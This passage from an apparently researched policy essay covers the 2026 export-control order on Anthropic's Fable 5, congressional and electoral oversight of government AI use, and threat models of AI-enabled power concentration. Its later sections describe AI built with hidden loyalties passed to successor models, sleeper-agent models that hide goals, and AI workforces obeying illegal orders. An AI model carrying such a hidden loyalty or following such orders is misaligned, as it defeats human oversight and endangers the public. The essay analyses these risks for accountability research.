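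On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

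Lutnick's stated reason for the export controls was that military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the technique could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. On Sacks's account, the government used export controls reluctantly, after first asking Anthropic to act.

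Anthropic's version is very different. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

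The government's general worry was reasonable. Anthropic itself had warned for months about what Mythos models could do to other people's software. The security researcher Peter Girnus said in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government may eventually believe it. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the particular technique gave China's spies nothing they couldn't get from a Chinese model. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. A judge with access to the Amazon report and a couple of independent experts could probably have determined whether the tests were right.

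Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic again. Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. But at the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers that month. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, published a more charitable reading, in which officials had a real safety concern and used export controls because they had no better legal tool.

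### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter rested on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. That could justify keeping Fable 5 from a Russian intelligence officer, but it is hard to see how it covers a paralegal in Canada. The other was a section of the 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said this section requires (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

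Both grounds also assume that a foreigner who uses a model receives an export. Model weights fit the export rules fairly well, whether a company sends them abroad or releases them to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send questions to a computer that Anthropic controls and get answers back.

Commerce had previously treated this kind of remote use as outside its powers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown found those opinions still posted on the department's website in June. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had the power.

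The government has two plausible replies. One is that access gradually transfers some of the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do that, yet the regulations don't treat releasing the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

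Rozenshtein suggests a better reply, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. If a model tells a foreign user how to build a cyberattack tool that the regulations cover, the answer might count as an export wherever the weights are. That argument would justify controls on dangerous answers. To justify cutting off every foreigner from every answer, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to block the dangerous ones. Lutnick's letter didn't identify any controlled item that the models would help somebody build.

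Commerce would have had a difficult case under ordinary review, since it had changed its position without explaining why, but it would probably have won under *ultra vires* review. No statute plainly forbids the department from controlling remote access, and the catch-all clause that Katsas relied on is broad. The pending bill might not have helped a challenger either, because when the textile company argued from a pending bill, the D.C. Circuit answered that a bill Congress hasn't enacted can't create a clear legal command. The skipped notice process looks like a challenger's most promising argument, because the department had ignored a specific instruction.

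### Why no judge ruled on the order

Anthropic didn't take the order to court. Its technical staff met officials almost every day, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to want a quick settlement. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking a judge to throw out the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion, a legal-technology company, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada.

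By then the government was already easing its controls. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a group of approved organizations to use Mythos 5, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Legion dropped its suit, and one of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said every company building on American AI still faced the same threat (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

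The order had lasted 18 days. Even in a case as closely watched as Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills, the first ruling against him took 21 days and the Supreme Court's took 55. In March, Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. Judges can issue temporary orders faster, but the challenger must usually first show that it is likely to win, which is hard under *ultra vires* review.

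When the government withdraws an order, a court will often dismiss the case as moot, meaning there is no dispute left to decide. In a case before the D.C. Circuit (2007), an exporter challenged a State Department policy of refusing its license applications. The department ended the policy during the appeal, and the judges dismissed the appeal and set aside the lower court's judgment.

Legion might have been able to keep its case alive. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let an American continue suing over his placement on the No Fly List after the government removed him, because officials hadn't shown they wouldn't put him back. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by two of Legion's lawyers, Lutnick went further and reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.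 But a small company that has its service back has little reason to pay for a lawsuit it will probably lose.

The settlement also brought Anthropic and the government closer together. The company trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It promised the government expanded early access to its models, quick warnings about new ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Many of these steps are sensible for a developer, and Anthropic was already taking some of them. But it made the promises while the government was keeping Anthropic's best products off the market, and Lutnick's letter contained no criteria for deciding whether the company had broken them.

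In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the department hadn't needed other agencies' approval to send the June 12 letter. A congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with its voluntary tests. Kessler answered that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

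## Can voters and legislators hold the government to account for its use of AI?

Kessler was answering to elected representatives, who can rewrite the law he relied on or cut his department's budget. Voters can replace those representatives, and every four years they can replace the president. If judges mostly defer to the executive on security, oversight depends more on Congress and elections. In 2026 voters had real influence over the parts of the AI industry they could see, but much less over the government's secret use of AI.

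### How elections restrain officials

In a well-known 1986 model by the political scientist John Ferejohn, voters can see results but not how hard a politician worked. They set a standard and vote out any incumbent whose results fall short. The fear of losing makes the politician behave better. But luck also affects results, and the harder it is for voters to separate luck from effort, the more the politician can get away with.

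For that fear to stop an official from misusing AI, voters have to find out what the government did, work out who was responsible, and have a candidate to vote for who would act differently. If each of these had an even chance of happening, independently of the others, voters would punish the official only one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½).

Secrecy mainly stops voters from learning what the government is doing. In 2004, Americans re-elected President Bush without knowing about his warrantless wiretapping. Secrecy also makes it harder to assign blame, and a partnership with a company makes it harder still. After the strike on the school in Minab, people could blame the military's old records, Palantir's software, Anthropic's model or the commander who approved the target. An agency can blame the software for recommending a strike, and the company can answer that a human made the decision.

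When both parties agree about a foreign threat, voters may be unable to choose a different policy. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in long-range missiles. Secret spy-plane flights had given Eisenhower good reason to doubt this, but he wouldn't reveal the evidence. By late 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the United States was well ahead. Kennedy's opponent, Richard Nixon, had also promised a strong defense, and though the election was free and close, neither major candidate offered voters a smaller missile program.

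The Chinese threat can play a similar role in AI politics. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, that called him a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China". An AI industry group spent about $372,000 to air the ad, which didn't explicitly mention AI. Most viewers probably didn't know it had anything to do with AI policy. Gober won the nomination.

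### What Congress is allowed to know

Since the 1970s, a few legislators have learned the government's secrets on behalf of everyone else. After Frank Church's investigation of the spy agencies, each chamber of Congress set up a permanent intelligence committee, and the law requires the president to keep both "fully and currently informed". The committees write a yearly bill for the agencies and put the detailed budgets in a classified annex. The public learns the total budget but not what any program costs. Other members of Congress can ask to read the annex in a secure room, but they can't discuss it outside.

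For covert operations abroad, the president is sometimes allowed to tell only eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. Similarly, for the Pentagon's most secret programs, the defense secretary informs only the senior members of the committees that handle defense. The government could put an AI system for cyberattacks or autonomous weapons in such a program.

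Legislators who hear about a secret program in this way can't do much with what they learn. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was briefed on Bush's surveillance program and couldn't consult staff or a lawyer afterwards. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and felt unable to evaluate the program, and he kept a sealed copy of the letter. A senator briefed on a secret AI system would need technical help even more.

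In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He meant the bulk collection of phone records, but he couldn't say so because the program was classified, and voters didn't find out until Edward Snowden leaked documents about it two years later. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, but a member who reveals classified information can lose access to it.

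Committees do better when they have staff and time. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff spent about five years reviewing more than six million pages of CIA records on the interrogation of prisoners, and the committee published a summary in December 2014. The following June, the Senate voted 78 to 21 to limit interrogators to the methods in the Army's public manual, and the limit became law in the annual defense bill. But the CIA had begun the interrogation program in 2002, and most of the committee heard about it only in September 2006, hours before President Bush announced it publicly.

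### Defense bills and AI

The annual defense bill is also Congress's best chance to regulate military AI, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. So far it has mostly used these bills to ask for information. The bill for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The next one, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives its own policy on such weapons. It also requires the Pentagon to create a team to assess the AI models it uses and a committee to prepare for AGI.

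Reports can help Congress notice a problem, but the Pentagon still sets the policy on autonomous weapons, so a defense secretary can rewrite it. In March 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would write limits on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance into law. Officials can fairly object that a detailed statute may be out of date within a year, but that objection is weaker against a short rule, such as requiring a person to approve each lethal strike.

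Congress has done less about the government's use of AI at home. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a warrant or other court order to get. The Senate never voted on it, so an agency can still buy Americans' location records from a data broker and have a model search them.

### State laws as a second center of authority

States have passed rules for frontier developers that Congress has not. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects some whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up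 to $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois law is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

These laws make it easier for the public to learn about AI without help from the federal government. If the White House tells its testing center to stop publishing evaluations, a developer still has to publish the framework that California requires. California also gets regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use only internally, but it keeps them confidential. The states have very little authority over the federal government, so although California can make Anthropic report an accident in its own laboratory, it can't make the NSA report what it does with Mythos.

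The industry's supporters in Washington have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove its own version of the ban. Another attempt, through the defense bill, failed that December. Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous.

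An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the White House can pressure individual legislators. Early in 2026 it pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. While campaigning for the state Senate, Fiefia criticized the AI industry's political money, and he won his race in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). His case shows that support for state regulation crosses party lines.

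There is a good argument for a single national law. A company that sells the same model everywhere would rather not comply with fifty sets of state rules, and a voter in Texas has no say in California's. Even Anthropic, which has paid to defend state laws, has circulated a draft federal bill that would override some of them. But most attempts so far would have removed the state rules without comparable national replacements.

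### AI money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily to influence who would write those rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers and a few rich individuals to political groups before the midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) reports that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats by Election Day, including $50.2 million to help Democrats.

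Most of this money came from two rival networks. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it started in August 2025 with around $100 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million.

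The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. In February Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit that opposes freezing state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards, according to WYSU (2026). Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries. But only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October went to contested general-election races.

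Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, give results for the most competitive races:

| Race | What the networks spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
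| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a group that supports data centers: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
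| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

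Neither network has a strong record. Leading the Future spent the most to defeat Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina the Democrat, Annie Andrews, used the industry's support against her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline". According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

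Republicans lost almost everywhere in 2026, so most of those in the table might have lost anyway, and their defeats don't show that voters punished every candidate who took AI money. The money can also buy influence without changing a result. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that cryptocurrency groups give modest sums to candidates who are sure to win, to reward loyalty and improve the groups' win rates. Most of Leading the Future's general-election money also went to safe seats. Those winners will sit on the committees that oversee the industry and its government contracts.

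The rivalry between the networks is healthier than a united industry would be. But they mainly disagreed about how the government should regulate AI companies, so a voter worried about how the Pentagon or the NSA uses AI got little help from either.

### Data centers on the ballot

Voters had a much clearer choice about data centers. On November 3, they considered 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict construction, by CNBC's count, quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were concerned about electricity prices, local control and the speed of construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject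 Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes anger over pollution.

The theory of accountability would predict this. People can see a data center and read their electricity bills. They know which company wants to build it and which officials can approve it, and a ballot measure lets them reject it without finding a candidate who agrees with them. The companies lost nearly every time, even though they had far more money than the towns.

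The votes could also affect the government's plans, because its AI runs on the same kind of hardware. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in US data center capacity. But a town can't approve a data center for hospitals while barring the NSA from using it. Trump has also told agencies to offer data centers federal land, where local zoning has much less force. If towns keep refusing data centers, the most secret computing might move to places where voters have the least control.

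It is harder to say how much AI mattered in the races for Congress. Fortune (2026) reported in June on research that ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen faster than any other. In a later poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85* that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hashim concludes that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. That seems right, since the country was also voting on an unpopular war.

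### What the new Congress could do

Democrats won both chambers, so they can investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", according to Stanciuc. Committees could demand the unpublished framework for testing AI models, the Pentagon's findings on Minab and the incident reports that developers send to the Super Intelligence Force.

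Voters did not choose Democrats for these reasons, but they may get more oversight of military AI anyway. The three-step theory leaves out this advantage of elections. Voters who are angry about prices can elect people who have their own reasons to investigate the government's use of AI.

New laws will be harder to pass. The day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Even then, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. They could attach limits on AI to the defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. But the leading intelligence Democrats want to renew Section 702 before the new members arrive, which suggests that the parties may not disagree much about the most secret programs.

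The administration can also delay investigations. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, and he did not testify until June 2021. A private company has no executive privilege to invoke, so Congress can often get answers from a developer sooner than from an agency. Congress would lose much of that advantage if the government classified the developer's work.

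### Did the president respond to the public?

Trump's language about AI changed quickly that fall. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Twenty days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

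The timing fits an explanation based on public opinion. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September had sharply increased attention to the risk of extinction, and Republicans faced an election within weeks. Trump can't run for president again, but he had good reason to fear a Democratic Congress. A politician in that position would probably avoid telling worried voters that they had fallen for a hoax.

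But officials had grown more worried about AI since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the June order on testing came before the surge in public concern. The White House also needed the companies' agreement for its September 29 accord, so it may have been planning an announcement before Trump made the "hoax" remark. The task force was not a large concession to people who wanted regulation, since it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

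Trump's behavior after the election is probably the best evidence. If he had been adjusting his policy to suit voters, losing both chambers should have pushed him further toward regulation. But on November 19, sixteen days after the vote, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Public concern probably changed how he talked about AI, and perhaps when he announced the task force, but there is much less evidence that it changed what the government does.

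The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that governments often calm a worried public with gestures while organized interests get the material benefits. A task force could work this way, because people who hear that the president is dealing with AI may stop asking what he has done. The task force's deadline falls about six weeks after the new Congress convenes. If the task force then proposes rules that bind the companies or publishes the testing framework, the case that the government is really responding to the public will be much stronger.

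## What does advanced AI change that earlier security programs did not?

American governments have hidden programs from voters, judges and most of Congress, but never from the people who ran them. The Manhattan Project needed 120,000 workers. Bush's surveillance program needed technicians like Mark Klein, who kept AT&T documents about it, and Justice Department lawyers. Bush gave up part of the program in 2004 because the lawyers nearly resigned. If AI systems did these jobs, officials could run similar programs with far fewer people who might object.

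In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only the power that other people lend him, and would fall if they stopped serving. Some coups have failed for roughly this reason. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Most people obey most orders, and plenty of soldiers have fired on crowds, but a ruler can't be sure in advance who will obey, and that uncertainty probably deters many illegal orders.

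### Three ways to need fewer people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways in which advanced AI could free leaders from this dependence: AI that openly obeys only them, AI with a hidden loyalty, and powerful AI that nobody else can use.

Leaders could end up with AI that obeys only them without having plotted to get it. Forethought imagines a military that buys robots in a hurry because war seems close. The president is commander in chief, so it seems reasonable for the robots to follow presidential orders. The designers train them to obey both the law and the president, but nobody decides which comes first if they conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that many soldiers would have refused. This is hard to fix in advance, because a president has real authority over the army, and in a constitutional crisis even lawyers may disagree about which orders are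 legal.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would work for the army while secretly taking orders from somebody else. Forethought thinks an executive at an AI developer is the person most likely to arrange this. Once AI systems do the company's research, the executive could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. Each model would then build it into its successor, until the army bought one of them. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But when Forethought published its analysis in April 2025, putting a hidden loyalty into a major product would have taken a lot of skilled work, so several engineers would have known.

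Exclusive access to advanced AI is dangerous even if no AI system works in the army or the civil service. A small group could gain a great deal of power if it alone had the best models for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. If everyone had those models, the group's opponents could use them to defend themselves. Forethought expects access to narrow, because fewer companies will be able to afford the largest training runs, and because executives and senior officials may demand models that other employees can't use.

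Some of this narrowing has already happened. The government and its trusted partners can see certain models early, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models internal. They have good safety reasons for this. But a lead of a few months matters more when AI is improving quickly, and outsiders can't easily tell how big the lead is.

### How an elected government could remove checks gradually

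Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups by using or threatening force. An elected government could concentrate power without a coup, through a series of steps, most of them legal and each with a reasonable justification.

The change might start with the civil service. To save money, a president replaces tax examiners, benefits officers and government lawyers with AI systems and tells the contractors to make presidential directives the systems' top priority. The work gets done faster, and voters like the shorter waits. But a human examiner ordered to audit the president's critics can refuse, stall or call a reporter, while a system built to follow directives would do the audit.

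Advanced AI could let a president make fuller use of existing laws. Governments have many powers they rarely exercise because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labor, an administration could check every tax return, permit and grant report filed by groups that oppose it, and prosecute only the real violations. Each case might hold up in court because the abuse lies in the choice of whom to check, which is very hard for defendants to prove. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court required defendants to produce some evidence that the government had spared similar people before they could see its files on the question.

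Forethought is especially worried about AI replacing the staff of bodies that restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. In its fictional example, the ruling party wins landslides with finely targeted messages, the government blames its own cyberattack on another country to justify emergency powers, and the president dissolves the legislature. A real government could stop well before that and keep holding elections it was unlikely to lose. It would never have to order soldiers to storm a parliament, so it would not face a moment like the one in Moscow, when a refusal could stop everything.

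Going slowly also gives opponents time. Americans vote for Congress every two years, and the president's party lost both chambers in November 2026. The gradual path works only if the government weakens its opponents faster than they gain power through elections.

### How likely is somebody to object?

Suppose *n* insiders know about an unlawful act, and each independently has a probability *p* of refusing to take part or exposing it. The chance that one person goes along is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one objects is therefore:

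1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each insider has a 0.1 percent chance of objecting, a program with 5,000 insiders has about a 99 percent chance of having at least one objector. A program with 50 insiders has about a 5 percent chance, even if its staff are no more loyal. For the smaller program to reach 99 percent, each insider would need roughly a 10 percent chance of objecting.

Each of the 50 might be somewhat more likely to object than a member of a larger staff, because each would see more of the program. Orders to AI systems also leave written records, and one person with access to the logs could copy all of them. But leaders can choose 50 people much more carefully than 5,000, which would lower *p*.

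The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that insiders decide independently whether to object. People in a secret program hear the same briefings, read the same legal opinions and see what happens to the first person who complains. Suppose that in four programs out of five, a reassuring legal opinion cuts each person's chance of objecting to 1 in 100,000, while in the fifth the act is so plainly illegal that the chance is 1 in 200. The average is still about 1 in 1,000. But the chance that at least one of 5,000 insiders objects falls from 99 percent to about 24 percent, because in most programs the same opinion reassures everyone.

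One objection may not be enough, either. The NSA simply dropped the company whose lawyer wanted outside advice on Bush's surveillance program.

AI makes the independence problem much worse. Five thousand copies of one model are closer to one insider than to 5,000, since nearly all of them will respond to the same order in the same way. This could also help the public, because if the model refuses an order, the whole workforce refuses at once, which human staff almost never do.

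In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate the chance of a leak from real cases. His model adds time by treating 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ as the yearly rate of leaks that expose the secret, where *N* is the number of insiders and *p* is now each person's chance of leaking in a year. If that rate is φ, the chance of exposure within *t* years is 1 − e^(−φ*t*). To estimate *p*, he worked backwards from secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out.

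For the NSA's PRISM program, Grimes used 30,000 people and six years, which gives a *p* of about 4 in a million. For the FBI's flawed forensic work, which a chemist at its laboratory exposed, he used 500 people and six years, and got about 1 in 4,000. Those two estimates imply the following chances of exposure within ten years:

| Each insider's yearly chance of leaking | 5,000 insiders | 50 insiders |
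|---|---|---|
| About 4 in a million (PRISM) | 18% | 0.2% |
| About 1 in 4,000 (FBI forensics) | 99.9% | 11% |

These estimates are very rough. The figure of 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 1,000 people knew, *p* would be 30 times higher. Grimes chose the large number to show that even extremely discreet plotters could not have faked the moon landings. His method also has a bias in the other direction, which he acknowledges, because it uses only secrets that came out and so may overstate how likely leaks are. He also assumes that people leak independently.

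The comparison between the columns is more reliable than any single number. Under either estimate, a program with 50 insiders is far less likely to be exposed than one with 5,000. Grimes concludes that when conspiracies stay secret, it is probably more because few people know about them than because those people are unusually good at keeping quiet. AI would let a large program have as few insiders as a small one.

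### Surveillance without analysts

In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees, and roughly twice as many informants, to watch 16 million people. Few governments could afford that. American agencies hold or can buy enormous amounts of data about Americans, but until recently a person had to look at most of it before it was useful. Spending half an hour a month on the records of each of 340 million Americans would take about 2 billion hours a year, or a million full-time analysts.

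Suppose one person's records for a month total 20,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), or around 15,000 words, and a cheap model costs $1 per million tokens. Reading everybody's records would then cost about $82 million a year. In 2013 the NSA budgeted more than three times as much just to pay companies for access to their networks.

The law does little to stop this, because it mostly controls how the government gets data. Once an agency lawfully holds the records, it can usually have a model read them without a new warrant, a vote in Congress, or a phone company's help. In a 2012 case about GPS tracking, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Following somebody for a month took a large team, so the police rarely did it.

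Courts can adapt to cheaper surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone-location records, partly because such tracking had become cheap and easy. But the police in that case had demanded the records from phone companies, and government lawyers have argued that the ruling doesn't apply when an agency buys similar records from a data broker.

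A government would still need some human labor. A model that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would flag 340,000 innocent Americans, and investigating them properly would take many agents. A government that only wanted to frighten people could skip the investigations. After the Snowden disclosures, people looked up sensitive subjects less often, even though they knew no analyst could read everything. They might be much more cautious if they believed a machine was reading everything.

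### A state that needs its citizens less

Citizens could also lose influence without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, work and fight. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers helped push states to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. If AI supplied the revenue, the labor and the security forces, a government would lose less by ignoring the public.

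Their main comparison is with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue. Their rulers don't need to tax the public much, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national output, and individual income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue. If most income went to AI companies, the government would have to tax those companies instead. That could also lead the government and AI developers to merge, because a government that depended on the profits of three or four developers would have a strong reason not to close one of them or break it up.

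The early stages might look like good government, since Kulveit and colleagues expect less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. People would still vote, but the politicians they elected would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Oversight boards would need more AI to understand what those systems were doing. Protests would matter less if the government could predict them and didn't need the protesters to go back to work.

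The evidence from oil is weaker than the comparison suggests. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, also relies on the comparison. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals had not generally made them more authoritarian.

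But Norway still needed its people to be nurses, engineers and soldiers. No country has had a source of wealth that could replace its taxpayers, workers and army together, so the history of oil can't settle the question. The best reply is that people the state no longer needs would still have votes, which they could use early on to demand a share of AI's profits and limits on what the government does with AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that voting matters, but they doubt it would stay effective for long without the other pressures behind it, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

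### How much work have AI developers automated?

All these arguments depend on how far AI can replace people. AI developers are a good place to check, because they use it heavily and because hidden loyalties would most likely start there.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent labor for every workday of human labor, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

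These numbers make it look as if AI has replaced people more completely than it has. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates its agents finished, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the improvement may not come from better models. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to release a system.

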